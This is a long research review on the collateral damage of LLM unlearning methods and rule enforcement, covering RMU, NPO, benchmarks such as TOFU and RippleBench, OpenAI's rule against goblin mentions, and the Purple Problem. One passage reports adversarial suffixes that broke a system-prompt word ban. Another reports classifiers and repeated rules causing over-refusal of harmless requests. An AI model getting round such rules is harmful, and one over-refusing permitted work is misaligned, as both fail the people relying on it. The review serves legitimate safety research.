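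Most methods penalize whole sentences in the forget set, the material a model should lose, even when only a few words carry the fact to be removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example answer "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*". Only *Carrie* needs to be removed, because the rest is ordinary English that the model needs elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the tokens in replies to questions about real people carried the facts in question.

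Gradient ascent, or loss maximization, raises the model's loss on the forget texts, usually with a retain term to protect what the model should keep. The loss is the average of −log *p* over a text's tokens, so it is higher for texts the model finds less likely. It can rise without limit, as it can for a single forbidden word, so gentler variants push less as the forget texts become less likely. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's −log *p* by *p*^*α*. With *α* at 0.1, a token whose probability has fallen to 0.001 gets half the weight of one the model is certain of. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget texts like the rejected answers in DPO, but uses no preferred answers.

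RMU, which the opening section introduced, works on the activations instead. Let *h* be the activations at one layer for a token of text, and *h*₀ the activations the original model would have had there. RMU minimizes

‖*h*(forget) − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* · ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *u* is the fixed random direction, *c* sets how far the activations should go along it, and *α* sets the weight given to changes on the retain set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes this as randomizing the model's internal representations. The later layers receive roughly the same meaningless input regardless of what the forbidden text was about.

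Neither method protects harmless knowledge that the retain set leaves out. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made models forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Their retain set was general text from Wikipedia, so ordinary biology had only the protection that text provided.

### Comparison with a model that never knew

Comparing the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set would let a tester separate losses caused by the missing material from losses caused by the unlearning method. But training a second model is expensive, and it is hard to decide which texts to leave out, since facts about Stephen King, for example, appear in reviews, interviews, quizzes and film credits.

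*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems with a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A model can learn about them only from these 4,000 pairs. Testers train an existing model on all the pairs, then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they train another copy only on the remaining authors, as *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes. This takes little computing because the extra training covers only short answers.

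Because the authors are invented, a program can identify exactly which pairs belong to a forgotten author. The comparison model also helps with borderline answers. A model that had never read about Rajeev Majumdar, the invented author from the opening section, might still guess from his name that he was born in South Asia. If the comparison model makes that guess, the same answer from the model being tested is not evidence of leftover knowledge.

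TOFU scores forgetting with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether numbers computed from the outputs of the unlearned model and the comparison model could have come from the same distribution. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts a *p*-value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. This standard is generous, because a high *p*-value only means that the test found no clear difference. The smallest version of the task has just 40 questions to forget, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

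None of the unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 was effective. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) soon reported much better scores for both forgetting and usefulness, but noted that the TOFU benchmark doesn't test closely related knowledge that the model should keep. Its questions cover the other invented authors, real authors (about 100 questions) and general facts (117 questions), so a model could do well on all of them and still have lost knowledge closely related to what it was made to forget.

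A comparison model can also show how much of the damage is avoidable. Ling and colleagues used MUSE-Books, a benchmark that supplies one model trained on certain books and another trained without them. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Trained without the books | 29.2 | 69.1 |
| Loss maximization with a retain term | 21.9 | 37.2 |
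| NPO with a retain term | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 53.2 |
| RA² | 26.6 | 55.4 |

The model trained without the books knew as much of the other material as the original did, so forgetting the books need not reduce other knowledge. The four unlearned models lost between 12 and 30 points on that material, and all of this loss looks unnecessary. They also forgot more about the books than they had to, since they knew less about them than a model that had never trained on them. Two other methods kept almost all the other knowledge but removed hardly any knowledge of the books.

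### How far the damage spreads

A single fact is hard to change in isolation because it implies others. A model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. RippleEdits, a set of tests for edited facts, checks whether a model draws such conclusions and whether unrelated facts about the same person stay the same. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it to LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in blanks. After successful edits, LLaDA got a third of the logical conclusions right and Dream got half, though these figures come from only nine and eight edits. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) studied 11,427 facts and found that an edit can disturb facts far removed from the edited one. Prohibiting one fact can therefore leave its implications in place and damage facts the prohibition doesn't cover.

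In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how the damage from removing a whole topic spreads. They took 584 topics from the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. For each topic, they ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by similarity and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five questions about each article. The articles closest to "Influenza B virus" are about other kinds of flu. "Herd immunity" is a few hundred places down, and after about 500 places the articles are unrelated. The ranking sometimes matches the word instead of the subject, so the neighbors of Agent Orange, the herbicide, include a punk album and the color orange.

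They then tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct after each of eight unlearning methods. Every method did the most damage close to the removed topics, and with nearly all of them the damage shrank with distance. Loss maximization with a retain term was one of two methods that did a lot of damage at every distance. Earlier MMLU tests of the same unlearned models had shown very little damage. For the methods RMU and ELM, the curve of damage against distance looked nearly the same in every base model tested, so it seems to depend mainly on the method. The curves don't show which method is most precise, because methods that removed more of the target also tended to do more damage far away.

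The removal was also narrower than it seemed. Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. The two sets of questions come from different sources, so part of the gap could be due to a difference in difficulty. If the conclusion is right, these methods damage harmless knowledge of more distant topics without removing much of the knowledge they target.

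### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that a model could no longer answer after unlearning. They tested four unlearning methods. They used three to make Mistral-7B-Instruct forget 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons, training it until a classifier found no harmful replies to those prompts. For the fourth, RMU, they used an existing version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology.

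To produce questions near the removed content, a language model picked keywords from each forbidden text and wrote a harmless question about them. If the text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the new question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. GPT-4o mini then discarded invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer. This left 161 questions for the first three methods and 105 for RMU.

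To find failures on questions further away, Ko and colleagues trained another model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions for the unlearned model to answer. A judge gave Llama-2-7B the highest reward when a valid question produced gibberish, and extra rewards encouraged variety. The researchers kept only the questions with the highest reward, filtered them as before, and removed many that were too similar.

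An AI judge scored the final answers from 1 to 10. In the next table, a failure is a score of 1, which usually meant an incomplete or meaningless reply. Before unlearning, the models failed none of the nearby questions and at most 1% of those found by the search.

| Method | Nearby questions failed | Questions found by the search, failed | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss maximization, retain training, random answers (LLMU) | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5%, 51.2% |
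| Loss maximization, KL penalty (GAKL) | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPO, retain training (NPOGD) | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 | 58.5%, 57.4% |

According to the abstract, "up to 98.7%" of test cases failed. That is 74 of the 75 questions that the search found for RMU. The figure is close to 100% because each question was included only after it had already made that model fail. The result shows that such failures exist and that a search can find dozens of them, but it doesn't measure how often a user would encounter one.

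The results for nearby questions are a more useful measure of damage, because the researchers wrote those questions without seeing any unlearned model's answers. The models failed between about a third and three quarters of them, while MMLU scores fell by at most about two points. The first three methods all produced no harmful replies on the forget set, so comparing them is reasonably fair. Of the three, GAKL did by far the most damage to nearby knowledge. Open-ended tests also revealed more damage than multiple-choice ones. On MT-Bench, which scores written replies out of 10, the LLMU model fell from 6.7 to 5.1.

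With RMU, Ko and colleagues suspect that the search mostly stayed near the forbidden subject, because the questions it found were only about as varied in meaning as the nearby ones. One of the questions it found was about how virology relates to other sciences.

Repairing these failures was difficult. When Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed, it stopped failing the nearby ones, as expected, since those were in the training data. But it also began giving harmful replies to 10% of the forbidden prompts, or 90% with a different form of training. They then added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the beginning. Harmful replies stayed at zero, but after each of three rounds a new search found questions with failure rates between 87% and 95%. The failure rate on nearby questions fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell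 to 27.6%, even though 100 of those questions were in the retain set every time.

Unlearning can also make a model worse at answering harmless requests because they have the same form as forbidden ones. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both pictures and text. The test tasks applied general patterns from the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", to harmless subjects. After RMU, the quality of the model's responses to these tasks fell by more than 79%, while standard tests showed only modest losses. As with refusal triggers, the training had affected features that the forbidden texts shared with harmless ones.

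### Knowledge that fails only in context

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Ling and colleagues asked unlearned models ordinary MMLU questions, first alone and then directly after a hazardous WMDP question. They scored only the answer to the harmless question. The next table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy; guessing would score about 25%.

| | Hazardous biology | MMLU alone | MMLU after a hazardous question |
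|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.6% | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |

RMU reduced a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge almost to chance and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. But the same model could hardly answer ordinary questions when a hazardous question came first. For example, it correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green when asked directly, but replied "This is a saaaa" when the question followed an introduction that mentioned biosecurity.

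RMU's design offers a likely explanation. The model has learned to produce scrambled activations for hazardous text, and its attention layers still draw on those activations when it answers the harmless question that follows. The knowledge is intact, but the model can't use it in that conversation. A student who asks about vaccine side effects right after asking about anthrax might get nonsense.

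Ling and colleagues' method, RA², is meant to prevent this. It collects 5,000 typical activations from retained text and moves the activations for forbidden text toward the nearest few, instead of in a random direction. To test whether the destination matters, they reversed the direction in which the activations were moved. Accuracy on hazardous biology stayed at about 29%, and accuracy on MMLU alone hardly changed, but accuracy on MMLU questions that followed a hazardous question fell from 43% to 24%. Since both versions lowered accuracy on hazardous biology equally, this is good evidence that where the activations end up affects the collateral damage.

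RA² still lost about a quarter of the original accuracy in that setting. Results also varied by model. On Qwen3-8B, RMU reduced the MMLU score itself from 72.9% to 57.3%, and RA² reduced it to 66.6%, so an ordinary benchmark would have revealed the damage there.

### Predicting the damage in advance

The choice of what to forget also affects the collateral damage. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, then measured the damage on the forget set, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about the other nine subjects.

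Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after plain loss maximization, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| | Perplexity multiplied by | Questions answered correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
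| Forget set | 5.0 | 61.4%, 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.5 | 57.9%, 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.3 | 59.0%, 56.2% |

Both measures put the three layers in the same order, but the damage looks much larger in perplexity than in accuracy. Perplexity on other subjects more than doubled, yet the model answered only 2.9 percentage points fewer questions correctly. It still correctly answered more than half the questions about the material it was supposed to have forgotten. The accuracy loss shrinks mostly between the forget set and the rest of its subject. The difference between the same subject and other subjects is only 0.7 points, so the questions provide little evidence that damage keeps falling with distance beyond the subject.

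Average perplexity followed the same order with Qwen2.5-7B and with two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL. The gentler methods did much less damage, but they also multiplied perplexity on the forget set by only 1.05 to 1.65, so the methods were not compared at equal levels of forgetting.

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. For each pair of a forget set and a set of test passages, they defined a damage ratio:

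*ρ* = log(rise in perplexity on the test passages) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

Here each rise is the factor by which perplexity grew. A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and a ratio of 1 means perplexity rose as much on the test passages as on the forget set. The averages in the table correspond to ratios of about 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for other subjects.

They described each pair of sets with 80 measurements of the texts, such as their length, variety and similarity, and trained three kinds of statistical model to predict *ρ*. The most informative measurement was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). Sets that were further apart damaged each other less.

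The predictions worked fairly well on a subject not used to fit the statistical models. Depending on the language model and unlearning method, the best of the three statistical models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in *ρ*. These figures are somewhat inflated because the best model was chosen by its test results. For loss maximization on Qwen, the best explained 75% and the worst only 26%. It is also unclear how well the method ranks risky pairs. For UNDIAL on Llama, Su and colleagues give a rank correlation of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same kind of test.

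The predictor was trained on 90 completed unlearning runs on the same model with the same method. It could save work for a company that handles many deletion requests, but a developer with only one topic to remove would do far less unlearning by trying the removal and measuring the result than by building the predictor.

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern inside a model. Before the main unlearning training, they measured how close each retained example was to the forget set in the model's activations. The model's answers changed more on the closer examples. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) predict the same pattern from theory. They show that an unlearned model differs most from a retrained one on examples whose representations align with those of the forget set, and they confirm this with image classifiers.

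Xu and colleagues also reduced the damage by sampling the closest retained examples more often than distant ones during training. Under two training algorithms, this raised scores on related knowledge by about six points out of 100, while the overall score for forgetting changed by half a point or less. However, prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts then worked slightly better. Even with this protection, the model's score on related knowledge fell from 87.6 before unlearning to 71.1 under one of the algorithms, while its MMLU score barely moved, from 63.3% to 63.0%.

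### Does shared structure cause the damage?

Closeness to the forget set could predict damage without causing it. Passages that resemble the forget set might also be more specialized or less familiar to the model, and so easier to disturb. To test whether closeness causes the damage, researchers need models that know the same material but differ in how much they mix the forbidden subject with everything else. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt built six such models for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026).

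Each model had 254 million weights and was trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Biology, the subject to be forgotten, made up about 3.7% of the text. Wybitul and colleagues put medicine, chemistry and earth science in a separate group of adjacent subjects and everything else in the retain set.

They controlled the mixing with a technique called selective gradient masking. In each of the model's 16 layers, they reserved the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Training on biology articles changed only these reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole model as usual.

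The six models were trained with this technique for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. To check that it worked, Wybitul and colleagues compared the models' final-layer activations on articles from different groups. By three measures, the activations for biology moved further from those for the other subjects as the share of masked training rose, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. The activations for retained and adjacent subjects also moved apart, by only a quarter to a third as much, even though the technique treated these subjects alike.

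Next they used three methods to make every model forget biology. The first was weighted gradient ascent with a retain term, and the second was RMU. The third, weight divergence regularization (WDR), trains on the retain set while pushing all the weights away from their original values. WDR's formula doesn't include the forget set, so the model loses whatever training on the retain set doesn't preserve.

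For each model and method, they ran four to six settings with five random seeds each and drew a trade-off curve between forgetting and cost, both measured as the rise in loss from the model's starting point. They stopped a run once the model predicted biology slightly worse than a separate model trained without any biology articles, because any further rise in loss would go beyond forgetting biology. The comparisons below, made at a rise of 0.4 on biology, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5, show how much less damage removing biology did to the most separated models than to the model with no masked training.

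| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower | Somewhat lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest result. The model with no masked training had the most damage to retained subjects at every level of forgetting, and the three models with the most masking formed a distinct group with less damage. The WDR curves lie close together and their margins of error overlap, so that difference could be small or even absent. RMU's fourfold difference is between very small amounts, since its damage to retained subjects was about a hundredth of WDR's. The RMU model with 20% masked training also breaks the pattern, because it did about as well as the most separated models.

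Performance fell more on adjacent subjects than on retained ones. The adjacent subjects are closer to biology, and none of the three methods protected them directly by training the model on them. A developer who removed biology from such a model and then tested it only on history and geography would underestimate the harm to its knowledge of medicine.

Because the articles and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, neither can explain the differences. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment still can't isolate the effect of mixing, because masked training may have changed the models in other ways. Most obviously, the technique concentrates biology in a few reserved weights, so unlearning might do less damage because it has fewer weights to change, even if the activations for biology and other subjects were just as mixed. The models also started with different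 losses, so a rise of 0.4 may not mean that each lost the same amount of biology. There was only one model at each level of masking, so the five seeds measure chance variation in the unlearning but not in the original training. Chance variation in training could be why the 20% model doesn't fit.

The models are also tiny by current standards. Biology is a broad subject with a clear label on Wikipedia, and a single person or fact would be much harder to separate this way. Developers would have to choose the subject before training, so the technique can't help with later deletion requests.

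## Judging whether a toy result holds for a real prohibition

A program that searches for "purple" never makes a mistake, so a test that uses that word can't show what harm mistakes in a definition would do. Most real prohibitions rely on a classifier or a person to decide which outputs are forbidden, and both make mistakes.

### One filter, two definitions

Kim and colleagues measured how much a classifier's mistakes degrade a model's answers. They used a simple output filter that replaced every reply the classifier flagged with "Sorry, I cannot help you with that". They ran it on answers to 300 questions from SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages, where harmful answers should be very rare. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

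One version of the filter used Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, and blocked anything that scored above 0.5. F1 didn't change for any of the five models tested. Another version used the classifier from HarmBench. It rejected 64.3% of the answers, and Llama-2-chat's F1 fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

The enforcement step was the same both times, so the 35-point loss came from the definition. The answers the HarmBench classifier blocked were also no worse than those it let through. Assuming a blocked answer scores zero, the blocked answers had an average F1 of about 54% before they were blocked, compared with about 47% for the rest. One of the blocked answers gave a quarterback's rating, and another named Switzerland and the Netherlands as the first destinations of the Huguenots. Kim and colleagues print five answers and write that the classifier misjudged all of them, but their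 table marks only these two as harmful. HarmBench's developers had trained the classifier on replies to adversarial attacks, which may be why it did so badly on short factual answers.

Perspective's result is only weakly reassuring because it comes from encyclopedia questions, which rarely produce text that resembles abuse. A filter that passes this easy test could still block a quotation from a novel, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective wrongly scores German text as more toxic. They also used the filter on a toxicity benchmark, where it was guaranteed to reduce violations to zero because the benchmark uses Perspective to decide what is toxic.

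The formula for the unavoidable cost can take account of a bad definition. Let *p* be the probability that the unrestricted model breaks the intended rule on some prompt, and *p̂* the probability that the written definition flags its answer. If the definition covers everything its authors meant to forbid, the smallest possible change rises from −log₂(1−*p*) to −log₂(1−*p̂*), an increase of

log₂( (1−*p*) / (1−*p̂*) )

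On the SQuAD questions, *p* was close to zero and *p̂* averaged 0.643. Any method that fully obeyed the HarmBench classifier would therefore have to change Llama-2-chat's answers by an average of at least 1.49 bits per question. For the purple rule, the two probabilities are equal, so the increase is zero.

### OpenAI's rule against goblins

The closest real counterpart to the purple rule is an instruction that OpenAI gave its coding tool, Codex, in April 2026 to curb its models' habit of mentioning goblins. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses in that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

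The reward that favored creature words applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the company then used model-written answers as examples for further training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

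OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so for Codex it relied on an instruction in the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the published instructions state the rule twice. The rule covers the six creatures above and "other animals or creatures", except when the mention is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the rule on April 28, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

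Although this rule began with a list of words, its boundary is inexact because a program can find the word "goblin" but can't determine whether a goblin is relevant. The rule would be unworkable without the exception for relevant mentions, because programmers use a library called pandas and a command called cat, and some write games about trolls.

OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with frogs. When it checked which other creatures had become part of the habit, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that discarded every training example containing the word would mostly have removed good examples. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples its filter removed, or how many of those mentioned goblins for good reason, as an answer about folklore would.

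Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose two measurements that would separate these cases: the share of replies that contain a word, and the share in which at least one use of it is unwarranted. The difference is the share of replies in which every use was fine, and a blanket ban could only make those replies worse. Suppose "goblin" and "frog" each appear in 100 replies, with an unwarranted use in 90 of the goblin replies but only 10 of the frog replies. Banning "goblin" would interfere with 10 good replies to fix 90, while banning "frog" would interfere with 90 to fix 10.

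### Nobody has published what the goblin rule cost

OpenAI reported how often the words occurred but not how suppressing them affected the answers. It appears to have published no later update on the goblins, and no one outside the company seems to have measured that effect.

*Using GPT-5.6*, a later OpenAI guide for developers, offers indirect evidence. It reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests. Those prompts dropped repeated instructions, examples and wordy tool descriptions together, so the gain can't be attributed to removing any one line. The guide advises stating each instruction once and warns that repeating rules such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for plainly safe actions. The creature rule appeared twice, but it is unknown whether the repetition made Codex avoid legitimate mentions of animals.

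The creature rule may no longer be in use. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Codex*, a setup guide from the summer of 2026, includes a version of the Codex prompt without it. That version keeps a rule that appeared beside the creature rule in April, which forbids praising a plan by comparing it with an obviously worse one. OpenAI may have removed the creature rule, or DeepSeek may have, since its version of the prompt is for its own model.

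Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could easily measure the collateral cost. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex after deleting every line of the prompt that contains "goblins", so a tester can run the same model with and without the restriction. The tester could give both versions ordinary coding tasks and tasks that require mentioning an animal, such as building a database for a pigeon-racing club. If the restricted version renamed the pigeons or left them out, that would be a collateral cost. A third version, with the goblin lines replaced by unrelated ones of the same length, would show whether any difference came from the rule or from the longer prompt.

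Even a careful test of this kind would be weak evidence about prohibitions on useful words. Gizmodo's writer thought GPT-5.5 was using "goblin" roughly where a person would say "thingy". Readers lose nothing when a model stops using the word that way, and a judge might well prefer the result, as with the overused phrases in the Antislop experiments.

### What an easy rule can predict

Kim and colleagues argue that if current methods can't enforce a ban on one exactly defined word, it is seriously doubtful that they can enforce anything more complicated. This argument is about violations, and it is strong when the real rule is hard to enforce in all the ways the toy rule is. That is true of a rule against revealing a password or a person's name, because one slip breaks it. It is less clearly true of a rule against helping to build a weapon. Naming a chemical does not give anyone a working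 procedure, so a method that lets single words through might still prevent most of the harm.

Failure on a toy prohibition is also better evidence about a real one than success is. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues told Llama-2-chat in its system prompt not to output "purple", then attacked it with suffixes, strings of near-gibberish that an attacker optimizes and adds to a question. The model avoided the word 86.3% of the time when the suffixes were optimized without that system prompt, but only 0.7% of the time when they were optimized with it. The first result alone would have been misleading about how well the purple rule held, and even more so about a harder rule.

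Collateral damage in a toy test should be more informative than its absence. If suppressing one color word makes a model worse at arithmetic, which is unrelated to the rule, a developer should expect similar damage when using the method at similar strength to enforce a broader rule. Even if arithmetic survives the toy test, a broader rule could still damage it by requiring larger changes to the model.

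The other main argument for toy rules is that they let researchers tell where a cost came from. The French results from the Purple Problem are a good example. After the first round of DPO, Kim and colleagues trained the models again, adding attack suffixes to half of the training questions. The next table shows the share of French answers that contained "violet", which the purple rule allows.

| Model | Before training | After DPO | After the second round |
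|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 82.5% | 1.8% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 76.1% | 0.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama-2-chat | 63.5% | 1.4% | 26.7% |

Kim and colleagues treat the return of "violet" as a loss of robustness, but the rule bans only "purple", so Vicuna had recovered a word it was allowed to use. After the second round, it used the French word about as often as it had originally, yet it still wrote "purple" in only 0.7% of its answers to ordinary English test questions. Banning "purple" therefore did not require nearly eliminating "violet", as the first round had done.

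Adding the side effects measured for a method on a toy rule to those measured separately for a bad definition could underestimate the total, because errors in a definition can interact with the method that enforces it. A filter blocks only the replies its classifier flags, but a model trained on the same classifier's labels may learn a broader pattern from the mistakes, much as refusal triggers spread refusals to requests that merely resemble forbidden ones.

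*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which studies how trained behaviors spread between contexts, describes a dataset for creating a toy version of the goblin habit. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 10,000 user messages under a prompt that began like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and required a goblin in every answer, and the researchers kept only the answers that had one. When asked the time in Perth, for example, the model brought up the ancient wisdom of the goblins. Training on these answers installs the habit deliberately. That would suit a study of collateral costs, because the model's answers from before the goblin training can serve as the standard for its answers after a method has removed the habit.

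### Where one word is a poor substitute

A toy rule could understate the side effects of enforcing a real prohibition, because a model that can't write "purple" can usually write "violet" instead, while instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen have no harmless synonym.

Part of this objection is mistaken. The rule forbids those instructions, so losing them is not a collateral cost. The collateral cost is worse answers to allowed requests that draw on the same knowledge, such as questions about making a vaccine. The objection is right about these requests, because very little depends on being able to write the string "purple". Prompts like the one about the Purple Heart help somewhat, since they show what a model does when it has no good substitute, but they can't show damage to shared knowledge. A topic such as biology is a better test case for that damage, even though its boundary is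 less exact.

In a real example from OpenAI's guide, classifiers check GPT-5.6's output for cyber and biology misuse as the model writes it. The company says they may occasionally block legitimate work, particularly where attack and defense look alike at first, and that they sometimes pause an answer for several seconds. It doesn't say how often either happens. The delays are also a side effect of enforcement, and a test on finished text would miss them.

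A related objection is that banning a string differs from banning a concept. A ban on "great question", for example, wouldn't stop a model from flattering people. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and named particular words. The companion largely avoided the named words, but some of the poetic style remained. Vocabulary about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages it started, compared with 3.5% of the participants' messages. Its messages were about twice as long, which explains some of that difference but probably not all of it. This is one observation of one open model. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that lists of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgments.

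If a real rule targets a concept, suppressing a string will probably have smaller side effects than enforcing that rule. Researchers could measure how quickly the side effects grow by extending the toy rule in steps, first to "violet" and "lilac", then to the same words in other languages. A program could still check every version exactly. No list of words would fully cover the concept, because a model could always describe the color as the one that red and blue make, but a steep rise in side effects as the list grows would be a clear warning that the toy result is too low an estimate.

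The last objection is that The Purple Problem used three models that were small even when they were new. The extra cost of blocking and the formula for the unavoidable cost follow from arithmetic, so they hold for any model that draws its tokens from probabilities. But how far the effects of training spread depends on the model, as the French table shows for three models of the same size.

Tests on old models can overstate costs. Llama 2 refused many of XSTest's harmless questions, while the commercial models that Jordan tested in 2026 refused almost none. A larger model isn't always safer to modify, since the 70-billion-weight Llama in the Antislop experiments was more easily damaged than the much smaller Gemma. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in models released up to October 2026, so considerable uncertainty remains about current models. Usually only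 the developer of a closed model can test training on it, though outsiders can test instructions.

### A checklist for using a toy result

The table lists costs that a toy test can measure, whether the test is likely to overstate or understate each one for a real prohibition, and what to measure again.

| Measured on the toy rule | Compared with the real cost | Measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed answers blocked or refused | Probably too low, because the toy definition makes no mistakes | How often the real definition flags harmless replies |
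| Loss of quality when a synonym exists | Too low if the real rule leaves no substitute | Replies to allowed requests with no easy alternative |
| Loss of related knowledge | Too low if the real rule covers a subject | Open-ended questions close to that subject |
| Costs at a setting tested only on ordinary users' prompts | Too low if the rule must also withstand attackers | Costs at a setting that stops attacks adapted to it |
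| Change in output on prompts that provoke the word | Too high for everyday use | How often real requests lead to forbidden output |
| Cost of eliminating every violation | Too high if the real rule can tolerate a few | Costs at the violation rate the developer will accept |
| Any cost in a small or old model | Could be wrong in either direction | All four groups of prompts, on the model that people will use |

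The first row is the easiest to check and doesn't require enforcing anything. A developer can run the real definition over replies the unrestricted model has already written and have people read a sample of the ones it flags. If the definition wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, a filter based on it will withhold about 20,000 of every million harmless replies, and the developer should fix the definition before comparing ways to enforce it.
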